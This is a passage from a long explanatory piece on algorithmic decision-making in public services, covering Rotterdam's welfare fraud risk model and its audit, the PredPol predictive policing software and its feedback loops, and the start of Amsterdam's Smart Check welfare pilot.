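Correcting for the base rate never changes the order of the scores. Rotterdam invited the people with the highest scores, so the correction would have changed what officials could truthfully say about a high score but not whom they invited. The ranking goes wrong when the investigated members of a group differ from the rest of that group, as in the example of tips about women. The formula cannot fix this because it assumes that both rule-breakers and other people in the training data resemble their counterparts in the population.

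### "50 percent" better than chance

Internal city documents put the model at 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. The natural reading is that investigations of people chosen by the model found violations one and a half times as often as investigations of people chosen at random. On that assumption, and taking 21% as the rate for random selection, 1,000 investigations would produce these results:

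| How the city selects 1,000 people | Violations found | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 210 | 790 |
| By the model | 315 | 685 |

The model would find 105 more violations than random selection and reduce the number of people investigated needlessly from 790 to 685, so it has some value if every violation is worth finding. But the city could not count how many of the 315 violations were deliberate, because its label does not distinguish deliberate violations from unintentional ones.

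Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the model's accuracy curve and called the result "essentially random guessing". That description and a 50% improvement over random selection can both be roughly right. If 21% of 30,000 recipients have broken a rule, there are 6,300 violators, and the model's top 1,000 would include 315 of them, or 5%, along with 685 of the 23,700 people who have done nothing wrong, or 2.9%. The curve Mitchell examined plots these two percentages against each other for every threshold, with random selection as the diagonal. A point at 2.9% and 5% lies just off the diagonal. The model was somewhat better than chance for the people at the top of the list, but investigating those 1,000 people would still have missed 95% of violators.

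### Which people the model flagged

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED tested whether the model flagged some groups more often than others, counting anyone above the top-10% threshold in the training data as flagged. They tested statistical parity among the people in the records, for example between all parents and all non-parents. They also made two copies of the whole dataset that differed in only one trait, for example with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Comparing the scores from the two copies shows how the model responds to the trait itself.

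Language made a large difference in both comparisons. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when the journalists set all the inputs about Dutch proficiency to poor as when they set them to strong. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the people flagged as in the data overall. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the model flagged only 1.09 times the usual share, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to have.

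Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, but this result is less stable than the one for language. When the journalists repeated their tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones, the model flagged men slightly more often overall. Changing only a person's sex from male to female still raised their score.

They also invented two welfare recipients. "Sara" is a single mother with money problems, and "Yusef" is an Iraqi migrant who shares a flat and has not passed his Dutch exam. Both profiles start from that of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815 out of 30,000, where 30,000 is the highest risk. The table adds up the changes in rank that WIRED published.

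| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Sara:** a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| with two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |
| **Yusef:** speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 20,211 |
| shares a flat in a mostly migrant area | 5,245 | 25,456 |
| caseworker doubts he will find work | 3,290 | 28,746 |

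WIRED treats everyone above place 27,000 as at risk of an investigation. That is 3,000 people, but the city usually investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Both characters rank about 1,300 places from the top, so in some years they might not have been investigated. The ranks are also approximate, because the journalists did not have every recipient's score and instead generated 30,000 random scores with the average and spread that the city had given them. The trees combine traits, so the effect of each change on a character's rank would differ if the same changes were made in another order.

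Combining the two characters had the largest effect. When the journalists edited every record in the data to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times the share it flagged when every record described a single Dutch man. Some of the edited records may be unrealistic, such as one describing someone over 60 with a small child, and the model may never have scored anyone like that.

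The main limitation is that the journalists never received the labels, which the city refused to release on privacy grounds. They could show that the model gave people with poor Dutch higher scores, but they could not check whether investigators had found more violations among them. With the labels, they would have compared the violation rates of men and women with the same score, and the share of innocent people flagged in each group. Lighthouse Reports would have preferred to run these tests on the random sample, because the labels as a whole reflected earlier decisions about whom to investigate, but the city did not identify which cases were random.

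The tests therefore show which traits raised a person's score, but not whether the higher scores were mistaken. The results are still a serious problem for the city, because its own evaluation showed little benefit from the model. An extra 105 findings per 1,000 investigations, many of them honest errors, is a weak reason to make people with poor Dutch twice as likely to face a check. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has also concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Under that view, a real difference in violation rates would not by itself justify the practice.

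### Older welfare norms in the inputs

Many of the inputs that raised scores concern family life, health and migration. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) traces these categories to much older ideas about who deserves support. Welfare states long assumed a household with a male breadwinner, and officials watched mothers who did not fit this model. In the Netherlands, publicly funded research in the 1970s linked Surinamese and Antillean family structures with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. From the 1980s, reforms tied benefits to efforts to find work, and later debates about integration added a concern with language and culture.

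The researchers compared this history with the list of inputs that alderman Richard Moti sent to the council in August 2021. The list gives each input's importance relative to age, which has a value of 100, and shows which inputs the city removed that year.

| Input | Importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
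| Days exempt from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.82 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |

These values measure how much the model relied on an input, not whether the input raised or lowered scores. They suggest that the city's corrections were incomplete. The city removed the input that recorded whether someone was a woman but kept the mother's age at first childbirth. By its description, that input exists only for women, so the trees could still separate many women from men.

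Van Schie and colleagues also object that nearly all the inputs describe people's characteristics or circumstances rather than conduct connected with fraud. Some inputs penalise people for good reasons for not working, such as illness or caring for a relative. They say information on the payments themselves was missing, although the city's register entry lists the benefit amount among the data used.

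The history helps explain why the city held these data. Caseworkers record partners, children, flatmates and language courses because benefits depend on them under welfare rules, and the analysts used what the two systems contained. It is harder to show that old prejudices determined the weights, because a fitting procedure would also give weight to household changes if people often forgot to report them. Van Schie and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on settling this. A city can check its list of inputs against the history of its welfare policy before it trains a model, whereas outsiders can seldom run tests like the journalists' until a system is in use.

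El Aazani and colleagues reviewed 17 of the inputs in a similar way. They accepted age, missed appointments, reminders to send in information and type of household, provided the city controlled the risks. They rejected postcode, sex, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist and caseworkers' opinions of someone's assertiveness or appearance. They accepted age as an input in general, but a city with 52 young people in its data would still have little basis for scoring the young. The committee also rejected the modelling method. Because the model used hundreds of decision trees, an official could at most tell a resident how many trees had used the resident's age and how many had used the household, and nobody could meaningfully contest that explanation.

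### The audit and the abandoned successor

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit, published its report in April 2021, while the country was still dealing with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The auditors found that nobody could trace the city's ethical choices about the model, and that recipients could not find out what part it had played in their invitation. They warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. Responsibility for the model was poorly organised, and the city had no complete list of its algorithms. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

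Days later, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the council to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. They wanted the city to help people with their paperwork instead.

The city defended the model at first. Its arguments appear in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021), in which State Secretary Knops answers questions from the MPs Bouchallikh and Bromet. The city said that the model estimated a risk and did not detect fraud, that analysts had tested it on held-back cases, and that the inputs did not include nationality. An internal audit had found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. But testing on held-back cases can't reveal selection problems in the training cases when both come from the same set of investigations. Leaving out nationality also does little to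 prevent bias when some 20 inputs describe a person's language.

The city's software included a test for whether the model flagged people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status too often, but the city never ran it. De Rotte told WIRED that staff had run similar tests and had found some groups overrepresented among high scorers. Moti nevertheless insisted in 2021 that there was no bias in the model's input or output. The city changed the selection of inputs four times before it abandoned the model.

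Sources differ on when the city suspended the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the suspension to mid-2021 and WIRED to late 2021, while the Algorithm Register gives February 2022 as the end date. The city told its council that it last used the model in 2021. All of these dates are well before the journalists published their results in March 2023, so the 2021 audit and the city's own tests are more likely causes than the press coverage.

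City staff then worked on a replacement without outside companies. They wanted a model that was fully transparent, easy to explain and free of any appearance of bias, but could not rule out that inputs such as language skills would act as proxies for origin. In June 2023 the city stopped this work as well. It now states in the register that it is not currently possible to develop an algorithm that fits its policy. During the same period, Amsterdam was also trying to build a fairer welfare model.

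The register entry mistakenly states that the model did not process information such as nationality, age or health status, although age was the model's most important input and several others concerned illness.

Rotterdam still re-examines people's benefits. At the council's request, it agreed to send a leaflet in simple Dutch with each interview invitation. The leaflet explains what the interview involves and that people may bring someone along. Income consultants help with the forms during the interview, and the city planned to ask people afterwards how it had gone. A second audit in 2024 was less critical, but the auditors identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms in the city, when its public register listed 20. They also objected that civil servants were still making ethical choices that elected politicians should make. In October 2025 Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed revised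 rules for its use of AI, citing the auditors' advice and the European Union's AI Act.

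## Predicting crime from police records

Rotterdam could compare its model's selections with a random sample of welfare recipients, but police have no random sample of crimes. They learn of a crime when someone reports it or an officer comes across it, so their records depend partly on how willing residents are to call and where officers already patrol.

PredPol was the best-known US system for forecasting crime from police records. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it from a model of earthquake aftershocks, and the company that sold it changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. The software divided a city into boxes about the size of a block and predicted which would have the most crime during a shift. *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) describes the core goal of policing as preventing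 crime and disorder. PredPol had a narrower target, the number of crimes of certain types that police would record in one box during one shift.

### The aftershock model

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues describe the version they tested in Los Angeles and Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. Each box was 150 metres square. Every morning the software used the past 365 days of records to estimate a crime rate for each box and mapped the 20 boxes with the highest rates for each shift. Los Angeles officers were to spend their spare time on shift in those boxes.

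The estimated rate for box n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The sum covers every crime recorded in the box before t, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. The background rate, μₙ, is high in boxes that had a lot of crime over the year. Each recorded crime adds temporary risk, on the theory that burglars return to places they know and gang attacks provoke retaliation. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades.

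Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary there initially adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 crimes a day, which doubles the rate. The increase falls to about 0.007 after 10 days and 0.001 after 30.

Police records don't show which crimes triggered others, so the software estimates this. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each earlier crime triggered each later one. It then re-estimates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the values barely change.

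*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) objects that PredPol treats the number of recorded incidents as the amount of crime. A burglary that nobody reports adds nothing to the crime rate PredPol estimates.

The model predicted police records better than the police's own analysts did. Mohler and colleagues compared the forecasts in one Los Angeles division on days when officers had not received them. The model's boxes contained 4.7% of recorded burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, while an analyst's boxes contained 2.1%. Random boxes would have contained about 1%, and the boxes with the most crimes in the previous week would have contained 2.9%. The researchers acknowledged that victims underreport all these crimes, but noted that the model and the analyst worked under the same constraint. The comparison is therefore a fair test of predicting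 records, but it doesn't establish whose boxes contained more crime, because the model and the analyst may have favoured areas where residents report at different rates.

### Arrests, discovered incidents and victims' reports

A department can train such a model on several kinds of record.

| Target | How it gets on record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | Officers identify and detain a suspect | Unsolved crimes, and offences that officers overlook |
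| Incidents that officers discover | An officer sees an offence and writes it up | Crimes where no officer is present, including most crimes indoors |
| Reports by victims and witnesses | Someone contacts the police, who accept and classify the report | Crimes nobody reports, and reports that police reject or downgrade |

Reports from the public depend least on where officers patrol. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene about 6%. Reports of serious offences also depend less on whether police are nearby, which is one reason *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a study of a forecasting trial in Pittsburgh, focused on those offences.

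Victims leave many crimes unreported. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a US survey for 2018 in which victims had reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. A federal study cited in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 article by the non-profit newsroom The Markup, found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and better-off victims, so one cannot assume that poor or Black neighbourhoods always report less.

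Police then decide what to write down. The Los Angeles Police Department recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, an error that became known only in 2015. Some departments also record only the most serious offence in an incident, so they list a burglary that ends in a killing only as a murder.

### The feedback loop, with two districts

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. New records come only from patrols, which find 10 crimes a month in total, wherever they go. The table compares sending every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes against dividing patrols in proportion to the records. It ignores random variation.

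| Months | Records if all patrols go to the higher district | A's share | Records if patrols follow past records | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 and 40 | 64% | 66 and 44 | 60% |
| 10 | 160 and 40 | 80% | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| 100 | 1,060 and 40 | 96% | 660 and 440 | 60% |

When all patrols go to A, the gap in records grows without end, and each month's records seem to confirm the decision. Dividing patrols in proportion to past records doesn't correct the false 60:40 split either, though it looks more reasonable. If A has a share p of n records, the next recorded crime is in A with probability p. The expected number of records in A is then pn + p = p(n + 1), so A's expected share of the n + 1 records is still p.

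Ensign and colleagues model proportional patrols as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When crime rates are equal, luck in the early draws determines the long-run split of patrols. If the urn starts with 60 balls for district A and 40 for district B, A's long-run share will be between about 50% and 69% in 95% of runs. If it starts with 6 and 4, that range widens to about 30% to 86%.

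Even if police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, any difference in crime rates between two districts causes a runaway feedback loop. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district gains records slightly faster, so it attracts more patrols and gains records faster still. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only a little more crime.

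The second district can take a very long time to dominate the records. If both districts start with 50 records and chance plays no part, the second needs more than a trillion records before it holds 90% of the total. The process is faster when the crime gap is wider or the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimated drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. Crime rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with more crime, but within 1,000 simulated days the urn model was sending nearly all of them there.

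#### Adding reports from residents

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the patrols are. Suppose residents report a crimes a day in one district and b in the other, and a full day's patrol would find the same numbers again. If the first district gets a share x of patrols, officers find ax crimes there and b(1 − x) in the other. The split stops moving when the first district's share of new records equals its share of patrols:

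x = a(1 + x) / [a(1 + x) + b(2 − x)].

With the Oakland estimates, a = 3.69 and b = 2.82, x is about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. This error persists but is small compared with sending every patrol to one area. The calculation assumes that residents report crime equally well in both places. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback when many of the records were residents' reports.

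#### Correcting the records

Their correction changes the records before they reach the model. When officers find a crime in one district, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the 60:40 example, patrols find 6 crimes a month in A and the department keeps 40% of them, or 2.4. Patrols find 4 in B and the department keeps 60%, which is also 2.4. The two districts then add new records at the same rate, and the old imbalance fades. A department could instead keep every record and give it less weight where patrols are frequent, much as Rotterdam could have weighted its cases by each person's chance of investigation.

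With this correction, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated noisily around the right ratio in simulations. The department has to know which incidents its own officers discovered, because residents' reports should not be thinned out in the same way. Some police data lack this information, such as the crime reports in Plainfield, New Jersey, which did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had first reported the incident. The correction also assumes that an hour of patrol uncovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search more people in one district than in the other, it will count the extra finds as extra crime.

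### Drug crime in Oakland, and the company's reply

The Oakland estimates come from *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. To measure crime without police data, they combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them.

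Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. To test for feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the results back in. The forecasts for those places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

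PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company does not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes him as saying the company uses "the most objective data available". The company also said it relied on reports of crimes such as burglary and car theft, and not on arrests.

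In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum wrote that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could check the police data against a health survey. They argued that any unequal recording would cause the same problem, whether it came from police attention or from residents' willingness to call. Lum also defended using home addresses to locate drug use, since about 65% of the incidents concerned possession and people mostly take drugs indoors.

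The company's reply limits what the Oakland study can show about PredPol as sold. Police find drug offences by looking for them, whereas a burglary victim may call whether or not a patrol is near. The 20% increase was also assumed rather than measured. But customers did not always leave drug offences out. The Markup later found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said the company advised departments to exclude such offences but let them decide.

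### Unequal reporting by victims

Akpinar and colleagues tested the company's defence by simulating a system that learns only from victims' reports. They needed reporting rates by neighbourhood, which the main US survey does not publish, so they used a survey of about 10,000 Bogotá residents, published by the city's chamber of commerce and covering the first half of 2014. Across 19 districts, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of a crime, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it.

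The researchers simulated six years of crime at these rates and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol on the rest, and each day it picked 50 of the city's one-kilometre squares as hot spots. In the district of Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, the model predicted 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it.

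This error can occur without a feedback loop or biased officers. It would leave some high-crime districts with too few patrols, a harm that is easy to miss in studies of drug arrests. A simpler model, a moving average of past crimes, made similar errors.

A city that knows its reporting rates might divide each forecast by the district's rate. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, the model gave most districts about the right number of hot spots but often put them in the wrong squares. If 87% of crimes in a district are missing from the records, a few chance reports can make one square look much worse than its neighbour, and dividing both forecasts by the same rate preserves that mistake. A full correction would require a separate survey of each small area.

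The study simulated its crimes, so it shows how large the distortion could be but doesn't measure it in any US city. Reporting rates in Bogotá are lower than in the United States, and few cities have reporting rates by district. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), on Baltimore, applies one average reporting rate to all neighbourhoods and lists this as a limitation. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of otherwise similar areas, as a partial substitute for surveys. This could help an analyst decide which areas' records to investigate, but it doesn't estimate how many crimes are missing.

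### Records made by unlawful policing

Some police records are wrong because officers broke the law. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) uses the term "dirty data" for records influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices, such as arrests based on planted evidence and crime figures that police altered to look better. The researchers examined 13 US jurisdictions where predictive policing overlapped with official findings of police misconduct. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to the predictive system. Chicago, which used the Strategic Subject List, was one of the nine.

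The US Justice Department found that police in New Orleans made unlawful stops and arrests and failed to properly investigate violence against women. The city's records therefore probably overcounted some kinds of offences and undercounted others. From 2012 the city used a system from the data company Palantir that drew on police reports and cards describing officers' encounters with residents. Key city officials did not know about the contract, which the city cancelled in 2018 after a public backlash.

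Police misconduct can also distort victims' reports. In Maricopa County, Arizona, where the city of Mesa used PredPol, the Justice Department found that the sheriff's office discriminated against Latino residents, and warned that a "wall of distrust" made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. A model trained only on calls from victims could still underestimate crime in neighbourhoods where people avoid the police.

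The evidence more often shows that bad records and predictive systems overlapped in time than that the systems used those records. Richardson and colleagues found no proof, for example, that the misrecorded Los Angeles assaults had entered PredPol. They doubt that anyone can separate good records from bad after systematic misconduct. Jeffrey Brantingham, one of the researchers behind the Los Angeles and Kent trials, has argued for detecting and correcting biases instead of rejecting police data outright. A department that knows which arrests were unlawful can plausibly correct its data by deleting those records, but it can't recover calls that residents never made. Richardson and colleagues also point out that court-supervised reforms change how officers behave but usually leave the old records in place.

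### Whom PredPol targeted in 38 places

In 2021, The Markup and the news site Gizmodo published the first large study of PredPol's actual forecasts, which the company had left on an unprotected server. They analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties, comparing the census areas with the most predictions to each jurisdiction as a whole.

In 25 of the 38 places, Black residents made up a larger share of the population in the most-targeted areas than in the whole jurisdiction. The same was true of Latino residents in 21 places and of white residents in only 8. Low-income households were overrepresented in those areas in 27 places. In Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted an assault at one public housing complex an average of five times a day, although the company said the police had caused repeat predictions by setting up too many shifts.

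MacDonald said that the software had no information about residents' race or income, and that areas got more predictions because people there reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime to test that explanation, so its study shows who would have faced extra patrols but not how far the predictions departed from the real pattern of crime. Within many jurisdictions, an area's number of predictions was also only weakly correlated with its Black population share (the median correlation was 0.16). Some predictions in white, affluent areas were for shopping-centre car parks, where few of the people at risk may have lived nearby.

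### Under 1% correct in Plainfield

In 2023 The Markup checked whether the predictions came true in Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people. It compared 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 with crimes reported to the police, and counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the shift. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary.

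Even perfect forecasts would have had low success rates by The Markup's measure. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in those ten months. If each crime had fallen in exactly one predicted box, 1.4% of the 23,631 predictions would have been correct. Overlapping boxes could raise this ceiling somewhat. In the Los Angeles division where PredPol's model beat the analyst by more than two to one, it correctly predicted 46 crimes with about 4,680 boxes, a success rate of only about 1% by the same measure.

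A more informative measure is the share of crimes that fell in predicted boxes, compared with the share that would have fallen in randomly placed boxes. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 boxes of the size The Markup used. The last row of the table is based on the same number of predictions, each lasting one shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes, spread evenly over the city and the day.

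| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes in a predicted box and shift | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Expected from random boxes | about 2% | about 3% |

The software correctly predicted about seven times as many robberies and assaults as randomly placed boxes would have, and about twice as many burglaries. The Markup concluded that it did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That is too harsh for robbery and assault but reasonable for burglary, though eight crimes are too few to be sure.

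Random boxes are a low standard, however, because crime clusters in places that any experienced officer roughly knows. A fairer test, which The Markup did not run, would compare the software's predictions with the places that had the most crime in the previous year, or with officers' own choices. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers there believed they could make similar predictions from experience. The company told Elgin that its software might not work especially well in places with little crime, a warning that seems to apply to Plainfield too.

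Plainfield's police rarely, if ever, acted on the predictions. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted boxes, and officials said those visits were coincidences. Captain David Guarino thought the money, $20,500 for the first year, could have gone to a summer mentoring programme. The lack of use made the accuracy test cleaner, since patrols could hardly have deterred crimes in the boxes or discovered extra ones. But it also left no evidence on whether the software would have created a feedback loop or prevented crime. The data also exclude crimes that victims never reported.

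### Police contacts as points: Operation LASER

The Los Angeles police also ran a programme that ranked people as well as places. Operation LASER began in 2011. Uchida, Swatt and colleagues, who designed it with the department, say it aimed to reduce gun violence in the Newton Division, an area with more than 40 active gangs. According to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019), analysts gave people points for arrest records, gang affiliation, probation or parole status, and recent contacts with police. Each of the department's 21 areas used the data to list its top 12 "chronic offenders" for officers to watch.

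Counting police contacts in a score creates a feedback loop. If officers stop a man because he is on the list, the stop is a new contact that can help keep him there, even if they find nothing. A contact requires only an officer's decision to stop someone, whereas a victim's report at least requires someone outside the police to say that a crime took place.

The inspector general of the city's police commission published an audit, *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, in March 2019. It found that 44% of the people listed as chronic offenders had been arrested for a violent crime once or never, which is hard to reconcile with the programme's aim. Courthouse News reports that the audit also found that training was informal, that practices varied across the city, and that many people in the database had little or no contact with officers. The last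 finding suggests that repeated stops cannot explain everyone's place on the list, and it leaves unclear why some of these people were included.

The same office looked at how officers used PredPol. According to logs, they spent less than a minute at most predicted locations but more than an hour at a few. Such records would make it hard to tell whether patrols had deterred crime, or to estimate how much extra crime they had discovered.

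### What cities dropped, and what replaced it

Los Angeles suspended the chronic offender lists in August 2018, before the audit, ended LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Thirteen of the 38 agencies in The Markup's 2021 study answered its questions, and 11 of them said they no longer used PredPol. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". A spokesman for the police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said the town did not need to pay to learn that it had a shoplifting problem at a shopping centre. Police in Decatur, Georgia, still liked the software and used it alongside officers' knowledge to plan patrols.

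Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had owned HunchLab, a competing forecasting system, since 2018. By 2026, PredPol, LASER and Chicago's list were gone, but place-based patrol software survived under other names. Purves and Jenkins caution that the departments using such tools are hard to count because police publicise them so little.

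Cities can also use crime records without sending more patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts combined them with land-use data and found that many aggravated assaults were happening in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. These changes avoid the feedback loop because they do not add officers, but the analysis still depends on residents reporting assaults.

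## Adding a fairness requirement: Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Rotterdam had software that could check whether its welfare model flagged some groups too often, but never ran it. Amsterdam made such a check a condition of using its own model, Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch). The city began designing the model in 2019 and tried it on real welfare applications in 2023. It also disclosed the model's inputs, chose a type of model that staff could inspect, and consulted welfare recipients. Smart Check is therefore a good test of whether a careful process and an explicit fairness requirement can make up for a doubtful target.

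### From preventing debts to predicting investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to the enforcement department. Investigators there can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

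The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations of this kind and protect applicants from debt. Recipients have to repay any money they weren't entitled to, so catching an error before the first payment prevents a debt. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the national Algorithm Register, also lists keeping welfare affordable among the aims. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that catching as many fraudsters as possible was not the purpose. The city predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

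Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

This target is only loosely related to debt, because an investigation can end in a rejection, a smaller benefit or a corrected form, and these prevent very different amounts of overpayment. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", yet Bodaar's figures suggest that more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. If both figures describe the same kind of investigation, some applications must have been labelled that way even though the applicant had done nothing wrong. The amount the city would overpay if it approved the application as submitted would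 have been a target closer to the goal.

### Fifteen inputs and a model that adds them up

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier welfare applications and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcode, which can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. An older Amsterdam scorecard had included gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood. The designers knew that the remaining inputs could still correlate with these traits. Recent immigrants, for example, may have a different address history from people who grew up in Amsterdam.

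The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate number of points for each input and adds them up:

total = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Here c is a constant, and the fitting procedure learns each function f from the old cases. The software converted the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the city sent applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. Staff could see how much an applicant's assets had added to the total, which is much harder with Rotterdam's decision trees.

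*Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) argues that this makes the model only partly explainable. Staff can see the points for each input, but the statistics that produced them remain opaque, and an applicant who wants to contest a flag would get an explanation in statistical terms. The paper found Amsterdam more careful than Rotterdam in documenting its choices, but the city never made clear why it needed machine learning or why it hadn't considered simple written rules, which are easier to explain.

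### The clients' council objects

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, represented welfare recipients. City staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that she and her colleagues wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

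In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council asked the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform run by the city, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It thought it was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

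In response, the city removed age and some other inputs and continued. That dealt with much of the first objection, but the second was to building the model at all, which no change to the inputs could answer. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it.

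### Which errors should be equal?

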